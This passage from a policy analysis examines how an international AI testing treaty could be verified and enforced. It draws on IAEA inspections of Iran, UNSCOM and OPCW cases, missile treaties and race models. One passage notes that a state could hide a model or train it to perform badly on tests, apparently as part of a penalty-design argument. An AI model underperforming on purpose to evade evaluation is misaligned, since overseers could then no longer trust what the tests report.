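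Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, in which some important facts remain in dispute even after good inspections. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and such a decision is much harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models but be unable to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

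The opposing argument is that governments have less to argue about and can act together more easily once they agree on a fact. Wasil points to the investigations of Iran in the 2000s, when a trusted body's reports and briefings gave governments information that could be essential in such a crisis. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that Grossi, even without access to the bombed sites, told the Security Council in October 2026 that there was no evidence Iran had repaired them. That information is useful to a government considering another attack.

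The dispute over the September referral did shift partly from evidence to law and blame. Russia, China and Iran said the referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. Iran's foreign ministry complained that the board had ignored the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Support for the board's resolutions grew from 19 votes in June 2025 to 21 a year later and 23 in September 2026, although changes in the board's membership may explain some of the increase. Russia and China opposed the first and last of these resolutions.

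After the OPCW found Syria in violation of the chemical weapons ban, its members suspended Syria's privileges in the organisation, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil's account of the case suggests that agreed facts help most when a decision needs only a majority vote, because a finding can persuade enough undecided states to win the vote but can't overcome a veto. For an AI treaty, the undecided states might include countries that make chips or host data centres, and their cooperation could matter more than a debate at the UN.

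Brundage would probably accept much of this, because he supports an IAEA for AI and thinks some shared safety standards are achievable. He also thinks the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018, might have prevented the crisis if it had survived. That deal combined inspections with an agreed limit and something Iran wanted in return.

### How the response affects the decision to submit

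Suppose state A has a new model and is deciding whether to let the body test it. Let q be A's own estimate of the chance that the model will cross the threshold. C is what a crossing would cost A, measured in months of lost progress, and R is the cost of refusing the test. V is the value to A of the body's report on state B's models, which A would lose by refusing. A does better by submitting if

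qC < R + V

If a threshold crossing leads to a six-month pause, A puts the chance of one at 80%, and the report on B is worth one month of pause to A, then A has reason to accept testing only if the penalty for refusing is equivalent to more than 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 months. A's developer will usually have tested the model already, so A may be almost certain of the result. If A is certain of a crossing, the penalty has to exceed 5 months, so the state with the most dangerous model would have the strongest reason to refuse.

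The treaty could attach the same consequences to refusing a test as to crossing a threshold, so that a state would gain nothing by refusing.

A might still hide the model or train it to do badly on the tests, and a heavy response to a crossing gives it more reason to do either. If a crossing would set A back six months, A was sure the model would cross, and B had a one in four chance of discovering a hidden model, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months of lost progress. If a crossing set A back only one month, the penalty would only have to exceed four months. This is a good reason to respond mildly when a state openly submits a dangerous model, and to keep severe penalties for refusal and concealment.

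The table gives rough estimates for the main responses.

| Response | Effect on A's willingness to submit | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Helps, because A can explain the result before others react | Days, if the treaty sets a deadline |
| Retest | Helps, because A has some protection against a false alarm | Days to weeks |
| Notice to all parties | Hurts a little, because more states learn what A can do | Hours |
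| Limits on access and tighter security | Hurts a little, mainly through lost revenue | Hours to days |
| Pause in development | Hurts a lot, because A may lose its lead | Days to order, but hard to verify |
| Loss of trade or chips | Hurts a lot after a crossing, but helps if it punishes only refusal | Months |
| Referral to a political body | Has little effect if A or an ally has a veto | Months to years |

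Retesting with fresh tasks is an easy way to protect A from a chance error, which is unlikely to happen twice. The body would have to confirm that it was retesting the same weights, so that A could not substitute a weaker model. The developer should also keep the model's release on hold until the result is final.

A pause needs a clear rule for ending it. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of the burden of proof. Righetti would design tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their systems are safe, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this fully. Miotti and Wasil's rule would make a pause easy to start but very hard to end, and A would have to consider that before submitting a model.

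Rewards could also help. Villalobos and Maas, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest offering members access to markets and a share in AI's benefits. In the formula, these rewards have the same effect as a larger V if a state loses them by refusing a test.

Iran's behaviour gives limited support to the worry about penalties. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the board passed a resolution urging Iran to apply safeguards fully, and Iran cancelled an agreement on restarting them at the bombed sites. The Western governments counter that the board's patience at other meetings achieved nothing either. Iran was also responding to two bombing campaigns, so we can't tell from this case how a state would respond to board resolutions alone.

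### Remedies that could act in time

OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and released the model's successor in November. If a political body had taken as long to refer GPT-6 Astra as the IAEA board took to refer Iran, it would have done so in December 2027. By then, few people would still have been using the model. Any restriction should therefore also apply to the developer's later models until the testing body has tested them.

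The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, which gave diplomats time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI could be hours or even seconds for some important changes, though he also thinks the most dangerous activities might take months.

The 2015 deal also included a much faster penalty, known as "snapback". If a participant notified the Security Council of a serious breach, the Council had to vote within 30 days on whether to continue sanctions relief. If the vote failed, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto could only bring them back (UN News, 2025). Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned about a month later, long before the board's referral.

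Enforcing the restored sanctions has been harder. Russia and China opposed reviving the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). They also vetoed a panel of sanctions experts (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). China's delegate blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the deal and the attacks on Iran. Snapback shows that a treaty can trigger a penalty without a vote, but the penalty will be weak if enforcing it requires one.

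An AI treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by making benefits temporary. For example, members might license chip exports to one another for 90 days at a time and renew a licence only if the importing state had allowed its latest test. If it had not, national regulators would let the licence expire without waiting for an international body to act. But A could keep using the chips it already had, so the measure would do little about the model in question.

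Notifying all parties could work within hours, because B could start repairing its networks without A's cooperation. A's developer could restrict the model's most dangerous functions almost as quickly. B could check this by trying to use them, but could not easily check what A's own agencies were doing with the model. No restriction would help once the developer had published the weights, so the testing body has to test an open-weight model before release.

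If the danger could develop within hours of a model crossing the threshold, even these measures might come too late. The treaty would then need a lower warning threshold, like the one in the Venice statement, at which the developer would have to tighten security and agree on emergency steps with the body. A would have to accept some restrictions on a model that was not yet dangerous, but they could be light enough that it would still be willing to submit the next one.

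## Who the inspectors are and who may refuse them

A state that does not want outsiders to examine its model closely can refuse the test, or accept it and object to the testers. IAEA inspectors work in a country only with its consent, and in 2023 Iran used this rule to exclude some of the agency's best specialists.

### How a state approves IAEA inspectors

Paragraph 85 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the standard text for safeguards agreements, sets out the procedure for designating inspectors. The agency's director general sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official proposed as an inspector. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The director general may then designate those it accepts.

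Under paragraph 9, the state may object when the IAEA proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, but the text sets no number of refusals and no deadline for the board to act.

A state could also keep inspectors out by delaying their visas, although paragraph 86 requires it to issue visas as quickly as possible. Paragraph 89 lets the state's officials accompany inspectors, provided the officials do not delay them.

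An AI treaty could copy much of this, with two changes. Paragraph 87 forbids inspectors to operate a facility themselves, so they have to ask the operator's staff. An AI treaty should not copy this rule, because testers would depend on the developer's staff for every prompt. Under paragraph 83, the agency names the inspectors when it gives notice of a routine visit, which can be as little as 24 hours ahead, so a state could wait to see who was coming and then object. An AI treaty should rule out objections once the body has given notice of a test.

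### Iran's withdrawal of approval in 2023

On 16 September 2023, after recently excluding another inspector, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

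Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, reportedly said the inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". Grossi objected that this made the agency's technical work depend on what an inspector's government had said about Iran. According to the IAEA's report that November, Grossi asked Eslami to reconsider, and Eslami replied that the agency's warning about impeded inspections had no legal basis.

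Iran later defended the decision in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It called refusal a "sovereign prerogative", pointed to the large number of inspectors it still accepted, and offered to consider new ones. Iran's account and Grossi's can both be accurate, because a state can remove much of the expertise in one subject by excluding only a few people. Suppose an AI body has 30 testers, six of whom specialise in cyber attacks. A state that refused four of those six would exclude 13% of the staff but two thirds of the cyber specialists.

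Inspections continued after the withdrawal. Two months later, the agency could still report that Iran had 128 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023). None of the public statements measures how much inspection quality suffered, so the evidence for serious harm is mainly Grossi's judgement.

The remedy in paragraph 9 worked slowly. The board took no action in November 2023. In June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawal, it called on Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA (2024)). That November, Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which Grossi welcomed in a statement to the board (IAEA (2024)). The UK government and its partners noted at the time that Iran had still not restored the original inspectors. The dispute was unresolved when the bombing campaign began in June 2025.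 By the end of that month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law (IAEA (2025)).

A testing body for AI could not wait nine months for a ruling. The treaty could instead allow each state a fixed number of refusals a year, with a smaller maximum within each specialism. A refused tester would stay in place until the state had accepted a replacement with similar skills. The state would still not have to give a reason, since it may suspect someone of spying without being able to prove it.

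### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), set up in 1991 to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, borrowed most of its experts from governments. Its spokesman, Buchanan (2001), explained in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, including him, while the UN paid only the support staff. The UN gave inspectors visiting Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs, but their governments still paid their salaries.

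In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed the United States had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages, and that American officials had passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The officials argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

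A more serious allegation followed in March, when *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and that the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to UNSCOM's task (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The report relied on unnamed American officials. The White House would not comment on it directly, and UNSCOM's present and former heads said they had known nothing about such an operation.

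Buchanan thought people had made too much of the spying and been unfair to thousands of inspectors who did difficult work honestly. But he agreed that some of what inspectors learned might reach their home governments, and said this was "impossible to police".

Iraq had already banned the inspections in August 1998, but the reports made it harder to restart them under UNSCOM. Arms Control Today judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC.

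The plan for the new commission, UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), made most staff UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Experts paid by governments could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. The UN lost some experience because of the change. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, expected to hire some of them to preserve their knowledge, according to Arms Control Today's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*.

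UN contracts would not have prevented the hidden antennas, because they allegedly came in through equipment that a government had supplied and its technicians had installed. An AI testing body that borrowed a state's testing software or computers would run the same risk, whoever employed its staff.

### The Russian attempt on the chemical weapons body

States may also attack the body from outside. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence interrupted four Russian intelligence officers who were preparing to break into the OPCW's network in The Hague. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reports that their hired car was parked beside the organisation's offices, with Wi-Fi hacking equipment running in the boot and an antenna under a jacket.

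The officers intended to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, according to an indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. A laboratory there was analysing samples for the OPCW, including the agent that Britain had linked to the Salisbury poisoning. The alleged targets therefore included a laboratory in the OPCW's network as well as the OPCW's headquarters.

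The same indictment alleges that in 2016 two of the officers hacked the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official through a Swiss hotel's Wi-Fi, and that their colleagues published athletes' stolen medical records after altering some of them. These are accusations, not court findings, but they describe two risks an AI body should expect. Its testers would be easiest to attack while travelling, and a state that disliked a result might leak a doctored record of the test. If the body signed every record when it was made, it could expose the changes.

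As the OPCW's host, the Netherlands was responsible for protecting the organisation, so it stopped the 2018 operation, with help from British intelligence. An AI body would need a host with equally capable security services, but services that good often work closely with one of the rivals. China might therefore distrust a host that could protect the body as well as the Netherlands protected the OPCW.

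### Four ways to staff an AI body

Treaties between two countries have rarely used neutral inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that in those between two countries, the two sides inspected each other 95% of the time. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more than two members used the staff of an international institution about 47% of the time.

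That record suggests that Washington and Beijing might prefer to send their own people. But direct inspection would expose much more with AI than with missiles, because a tester has to use the model itself, while an inspector at a factory gate can check what comes out without learning how to build it.

The table compares four ways to staff a body that tests models for both sides.

| Staff | Expertise | Loyalty | Leakage |
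|---|---|---|---|
| Career international staff | Good at first, but skills date quickly | They may not take orders from governments, though they may hope for a job at home later | Moderate, and greatest when they leave |
| Staff lent by states | High and quickly available | Weak, because their government pays them and controls their careers | High, since they return to that government |
| Mixed pairs from rival states | High, because both countries build frontier models | Each favours one side, but each can watch the other | Highest, because one of the pair comes from the receiving state |
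| Nationals of third countries only | Limited | Good if their country is not close to either rival | Lower, unless their government shares what it learns |

If an American and a Chinese tester both sign a result, neither government can easily call it biased, an advantage that mixed pairs have over the other staffing arrangements. Argentina and Brazil already send inspectors to each other's nuclear plants. But if one tester wants a high score and the other a low one, either could refuse to sign, and the treaty would need a third person to settle the dispute.

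Combining staffing arrangements would work better than relying on any one of them. Career staff from third countries could run the AI model and handle the full record, while a mixed pair checked the equipment beforehand and confirmed that the testers had followed the agreed procedure. The pair would not need to see the model's answers. Experts on loan could help design tests before the body received a model, so they would have no developer's secrets to take home.

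### Whether third countries have enough testers

Pay is a serious obstacle to recruiting inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. They give no source for these figures, but even the lowest industry salary is almost four times the highest inspector's. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

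Companies also recruit most of the people who could learn the work. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion article arguing for independent testing.

But the body would not need many people. Suppose it tested ten companies' models four times a year, and each test took five people three weeks. That would be 600 weeks of work a year, or about 15 full-time testers working 40 weeks each. Doubling that to cover test design, checking and refusals gives 30 people, compared with about 100 inspectors at the OPCW. They would cost $3.9 million a year at the top of the OPCW inspectors' pay range, or $30 million if each were paid $1 million.

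Governments could afford the higher figure. Buchanan put UNSCOM's cash costs at about $15 million to $16 million every six months, not counting the professional staff's salaries, which governments paid. It may be harder to get member states to let a new agency pay its testers several times what other international inspectors earn.

It is less clear that both sides would accept 30 suitable people. Apart from the United States, the network of national testing institutes consists mostly of American allies and the EU, whose members are largely American allies too. If China refused testers from those countries, as Iran refused three European nationalities, the body could recruit mainly from Singapore and Kenya within the network. Singapore's institute has relevant experience, but one small country would struggle to supply most of the staff. The body would probably have to train people from countries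 outside the network, which could take years.

Admitting only third-country nationals could therefore leave the body too weak to find out what a model can do. It would be safer to reserve the most sensitive jobs for them and let American and Chinese nationals do the rest.

### Former employees, shares and free computing

Testers also need to be independent of the companies whose models they examine. Hatheway notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. The body could instead bar testers from testing a former employer's models for several years and require them to disclose any confidentiality agreements they have signed.

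The ban on holdings should cover every frontier developer and the main chip makers. A tester who owns shares in an American developer has a reason to overlook a dangerous ability in its model and to find one in a Chinese competitor's, because restrictions on the competitor could raise the value of the shares. Someone with shares in a private company may be unable to sell them quickly, so the body might have to keep that person away from testing until they can.

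Free computing credits are harder to give up. METR, the American evaluator whose staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, receives credits from the laboratories it works with, according to Hatheway. This does not show that METR's findings are biased, but a small organisation that depends on a company's credits could lose them if it offends the company. That loss would matter most for investigations that need as much computing as METR's at OpenAI did. Hatheway makes a related criticism of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, which works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact".

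Under the IAEA's standard agreement, each side pays its own expenses, but the IAEA pays for any additional measurements its inspectors request. An AI treaty could apply a similar rule to computing costs. The developer would have a legal duty to supply a fixed amount of computing for each test, and the body would pay for anything beyond that. A company could then not limit a test by withdrawing computing it had supplied voluntarily.

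The rest of the budget should be equally hard to withhold. UNSCOM at first relied on voluntary contributions, and its first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, complained that he spent much of his time raising money. From 1996 it received a fixed 0.8% of the proceeds from Iraq's permitted oil sales, which soon exceeded its spending (Buchanan). States could similarly fund an AI body with a small fixed levy on all frontier developers. The companies would still pay for their own inspection, but none could reduce its payment after a bad result.

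## Reciprocity between states whose models are unequal

Rival states will probably accept testing only if both have to submit models. If one state is ahead, however, a rule that treats them identically may burden one far more than the other.

### Four kinds of equal bargain

The states could each allow the same number of tests a year, which is easy to count and check. But suppose state A's developers finish ten frontier models a year and state B's finish four. With a quota of four tests each, the testing body would examine all of B's models and fewer than half of A's. The number is also a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from seismologists. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed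 that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

Equal rules would instead require testing every model above an agreed level of ability, whoever built it, so no dangerous model would go untested because a quota had run out. At first, though, most of the models tested would come from the leading state, and B might receive reports for several months before it had to submit a model.

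With simultaneous release, the body would hold each result until it had both, so state B could not read the report on state A's model and then refuse to have its own model tested. The wait would need a limit of perhaps two weeks, because a warning about cyber attacks soon loses its value. A state that missed the deadline would not receive the other's result.

The states could also exchange different kinds of concessions. State A might submit its closed models for testing while State B opened its data centres to chip inspectors. This arrangement suits unequal states best, but it is the hardest to keep balanced because a model test and a chip count have no common unit of comparison.

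### What the nuclear powers accepted

The IAEA applies different safeguards to nuclear powers than to other states, whereas proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would usually apply the same inspections to the United States and China as to everyone else. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material in May 2023. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have only voluntary offers. Each state lists facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

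The nuclear powers offered to accept IAEA inspections because states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their own companies at a commercial disadvantage, as the British nuclear regulator explains in ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. The offers made the burden look more equal but did little to restrain the nuclear powers. In the United States, federal agencies first exclude any site of direct importance to national security, and Congress can object to the rest. More than 250 facilities licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have been on the list of eligible sites, and the IAEA has inspected twelve of them since 1980. The nuclear powers may also withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International notes in its account of the IAEA's conclusions for 2024.

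The IAEA had little reason to inspect more, because the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons. The small number of visits is therefore weak evidence about how a great power would respond to inspections that mattered. But it does mean the IAEA's full system has never been tried on a great power. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for equal duties, since it binds the great powers on the same terms as its other members.

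If an AI treaty relied on voluntary offers, state A could choose which models to submit for testing. It would have no reason to offer the one state B was most worried about.

### Equal quotas in the missile treaties

Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections when they ran them themselves. Under the protocol to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side chose its own inspectors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That allowed each side up to 185 inspections over 13 years.

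The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty set equal quotas for the United States and the Soviet Union but led to unequal cuts. Both countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the totals at 846 American missile systems and 1,846 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union accepted a common rule that required it to destroy more than twice as many weapons as the United States, which is encouraging for an AI treaty whose thresholds would at first affect mainly one side.

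New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect and that each visit covered more. Ten of the 18 each combined two of the older inspections. A quota for AI tests would need a similar adjustment, perhaps by counting weeks of full-access testing, because one thorough test can reveal more than several short ones.

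Quotas are also easy to enforce, since if one side stops admitting inspectors, the other can do the same. But that can leave both sides without inspections. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements a year after its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States had already left the INF Treaty in 2019.

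### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil share an agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear facilities. According to ABACC, inspectors first come to the agency for a briefing and to collect equipment and metal seals. The facility's operator accompanies them on site. Afterwards they write a report, return the equipment and enter their data in the agency's database.

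Nuclear accounting in Argentina and Brazil is the closest precedent for applying equal rules to unequal holdings. ABACC lists nine plants for converting uranium and making fuel and five power reactors in Argentina, compared with two plants and three reactors in Brazil. Brazil has three enrichment plants and Argentina has two. The same accounting rules cover all nuclear activities in both countries, so Argentina accepts more inspections of some kinds because it has more to inspect.

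The arrangement between Argentina and Brazil also took shape quickly. Nuclear Engineering International dates the first reciprocal inspections to a declaration of November 1990 and the founding of ABACC to July 1991. That December the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that provides for joint inspections by the two agencies (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*, 2012). The IAEA's presence addresses third countries' worry that two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations. Other governments might have the same worry about Washington and Beijing. The precedent is limited, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had an arsenal to protect.

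### How institutions inspect differently

In an analysis for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They separated treaties in which the parties inspect each other from those that create a new inspectorate or use an existing one. Inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors that send data continuously, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

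Treaties between two countries relied more on each side's own satellites and listening posts. All ten clauses that forbid interference with such surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties. Relying on each side's own surveillance favours the state with the better intelligence services. A shared monitoring network gives both states the same data, so it may be especially useful between unequal rivals.

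The comparison doesn't prove that having an institution leads to more remote monitoring. Institutions mostly serve treaties with many members, which cover different things from missile treaties, and a few large systems such as the IAEA's may account for much of the gap. A causal link is still plausible, because a permanent agency can maintain equipment for decades. Remote monitoring of chips would let the body watch both countries all year, regardless of the quota of model tests. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present.

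### When only the leader crosses the threshold

Suppose the body reports that A's model has crossed the threshold and B's best model has not. B might conclude that it has to hurry. It might also feel safer, if the treaty now restrains A.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model the first possibility. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each can give up some performance to make it safer. A disaster would hurt both. If both know each other's capability and even a tiny advantage in performance decides the race, the leader chooses this level of safety:

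s = min(1, Δ/η)

Here s is the chance that the technology works without a disaster, Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and η (between 0 and 1) measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. If η is 0.8, a wide gap (Δ = 0.6) gives s = 0.75, or a 25% chance of disaster, while a narrow gap (Δ = 0.2) gives s = 0.25, or a 75% chance. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why news of a close race can raise the risk of disaster and news of a wide gap can lower it.

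Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, across all possible gaps, openness is riskier than secrecy only if small advantages matter a great deal. In their main example, openness becomes riskier once a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

Their historical cases are mixed. Sputnik fits well, since the Soviet launch in October 1957 led Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that was only four months behind. The "missile gap" is less convincing. The United States built missiles quickly because it thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

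*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a company that can publish proof that its model is dangerous. The proof is also a sign that the company has made progress, so a rival may speed up. In one numerical example, 70% of companies with such proof are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the company is advanced. When publication is voluntary, advanced companies stay silent more often, which makes each warning a weaker sign of progress. The rival then speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If every company had to report, the rival would speed up after every warning.

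Compulsory testing could therefore make a verdict more provocative. Ding finds that a channel to defenders that the rival cannot see sharply reduces the effect. A treaty could not use such a channel for the verdict itself, because B is entitled to receive the verdict. The effect also depends on B believing that it can catch up, since an unbeatable lead would discourage B from trying.

Neither model includes a treaty that restrains the leader. Suppose B is three months behind A, both advance at the same speed, and any developer whose model crosses the threshold must pause development for a fixed period. A crosses it on 1 January and B on 1 April.

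| Length of pause | Smallest gap while A waits | Gap after both have paused | Gap if B ignores its own pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A leads by 3 months | A leads by 3 months | A leads by 3 months |
| 2 months | A leads by 1 month | A leads by 3 months | A leads by 1 month |
| 4 months | B draws level | A leads by 3 months | B leads by 1 month |

If both states obey, A regains its full lead, because B has to pause at the same point. B has less reason to rush, since A has paused and B must do the same as soon as it reaches that point. If B cheats, A stays ahead only if the pause is shorter than A's original lead. A will therefore resist a long pause unless the body can test B's model promptly and confirm that B has stopped too.

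B would be much less reassured if crossing the threshold only obliged A to restrict public access to its model, because A could keep improving the model in private. B would have the most reason to hurry its own development if the verdict did not oblige A to do anything.

### When each state gains by joining

Daley argues that mutual warning is plausible when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The harm from having to respond to a surprise in an emergency must also outweigh what a state would gain by hiding its progress.

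A simple calculation shows how the first two conditions work. Let W be the value of a month's warning to the state that is behind, and H the harm that the same warning does to the state that is ahead. Let f be the share of the treaty's life that A expects to spend behind B. If warnings are all that the states exchange, A gains by joining when

fW > (1 − f)H

and B gains when (1 − f)W > fH. If a warning is worth three times as much to the state behind as it costs the state ahead, both gain as long as A expects to be behind for between 25% and 75% of the time. If the value and the harm are equal, there is no range in which both gain. Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control in a similar way: monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Reporting only a threshold verdict would lower H, and so widen the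 range.

A state that is sure of staying ahead has f near zero and would not join for the warnings alone, so B would have to offer something else. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear help in return for restraint. Sharing can work where payment fails, because the laggard can resume the race if the leader breaks its word. When the prize for winning is large, however, the deal fails if the gap is too wide, because the leader has no need to bargain, or too narrow, because the laggard has too much to give up.

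B might also refuse a treaty that exempted models A had already built, because A could cross the threshold just before the treaty took effect and B could not then follow. Equal rules would have to cover existing models as well as new ones.

### Chinese models that anyone can test

The leading American models are closed, while China's best public models usually come with downloadable weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December 2026 that the best of these Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model on the market. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American model with public weights, was 177 days behind.

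Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models with public weights have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap can also be wider in the abilities a treaty would cover. When CAISI and Britain's AISI tested an earlier Kimi model in July, it scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

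The two institutes needed no treaty for that test. Just Security, an American law and policy site, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. Chinese testers can examine Ergo in the same way, but they cannot get the weights of the leading American models. Under equal rules, the United States would therefore give up more secrecy than China and gain less information that it could not already get on its own.

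The United States would still learn something from a neutral body's tests of a Chinese model whose weights it can download. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service in late October and promised the weights by 4 November, so outsiders could not test the weights at first. Maier (2026) adds that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. An American test of the download would measure the reduced version, while Moonshot might still hold the stronger one. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the model's scores earlier with private models.

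A fair exchange might therefore cover what each side cannot now see. American developers would submit their closed models, and Chinese developers would submit their models before weakening them or publishing the weights. A single rule could require every developer to submit its most capable version, whether or not it plans to release it.

The consequences of crossing a threshold would still differ. An American company could keep selling a closed model with tighter controls. A Chinese company could not take back weights that people had already downloaded, so it might have to keep the model closed and give up the openness on which it competes. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to the American model's safer functions.

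## Legal authority to make private developers submit their models

A treaty requiring rival states to submit their most capable models would bind only the governments that joined it. Private companies own those models, and a treaty body normally cannot give them orders. Each state would have to pass a law, known as implementing legislation, that compels its own companies to cooperate. If a developer refused a test, the neutral testing body could complain only to the developer's government, whose officials and courts would have to enforce the law.

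For the United States to require developers to submit their models under a treaty, two thirds of the senators voting must approve the treaty, and then both houses of Congress must pass a statute. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty commitment is not enforceable domestic law unless Congress passes legislation to implement it or the treaty was meant to be enforceable without legislation. Without a statute, an American developer could lawfully refuse testers whom the government had promised to admit.

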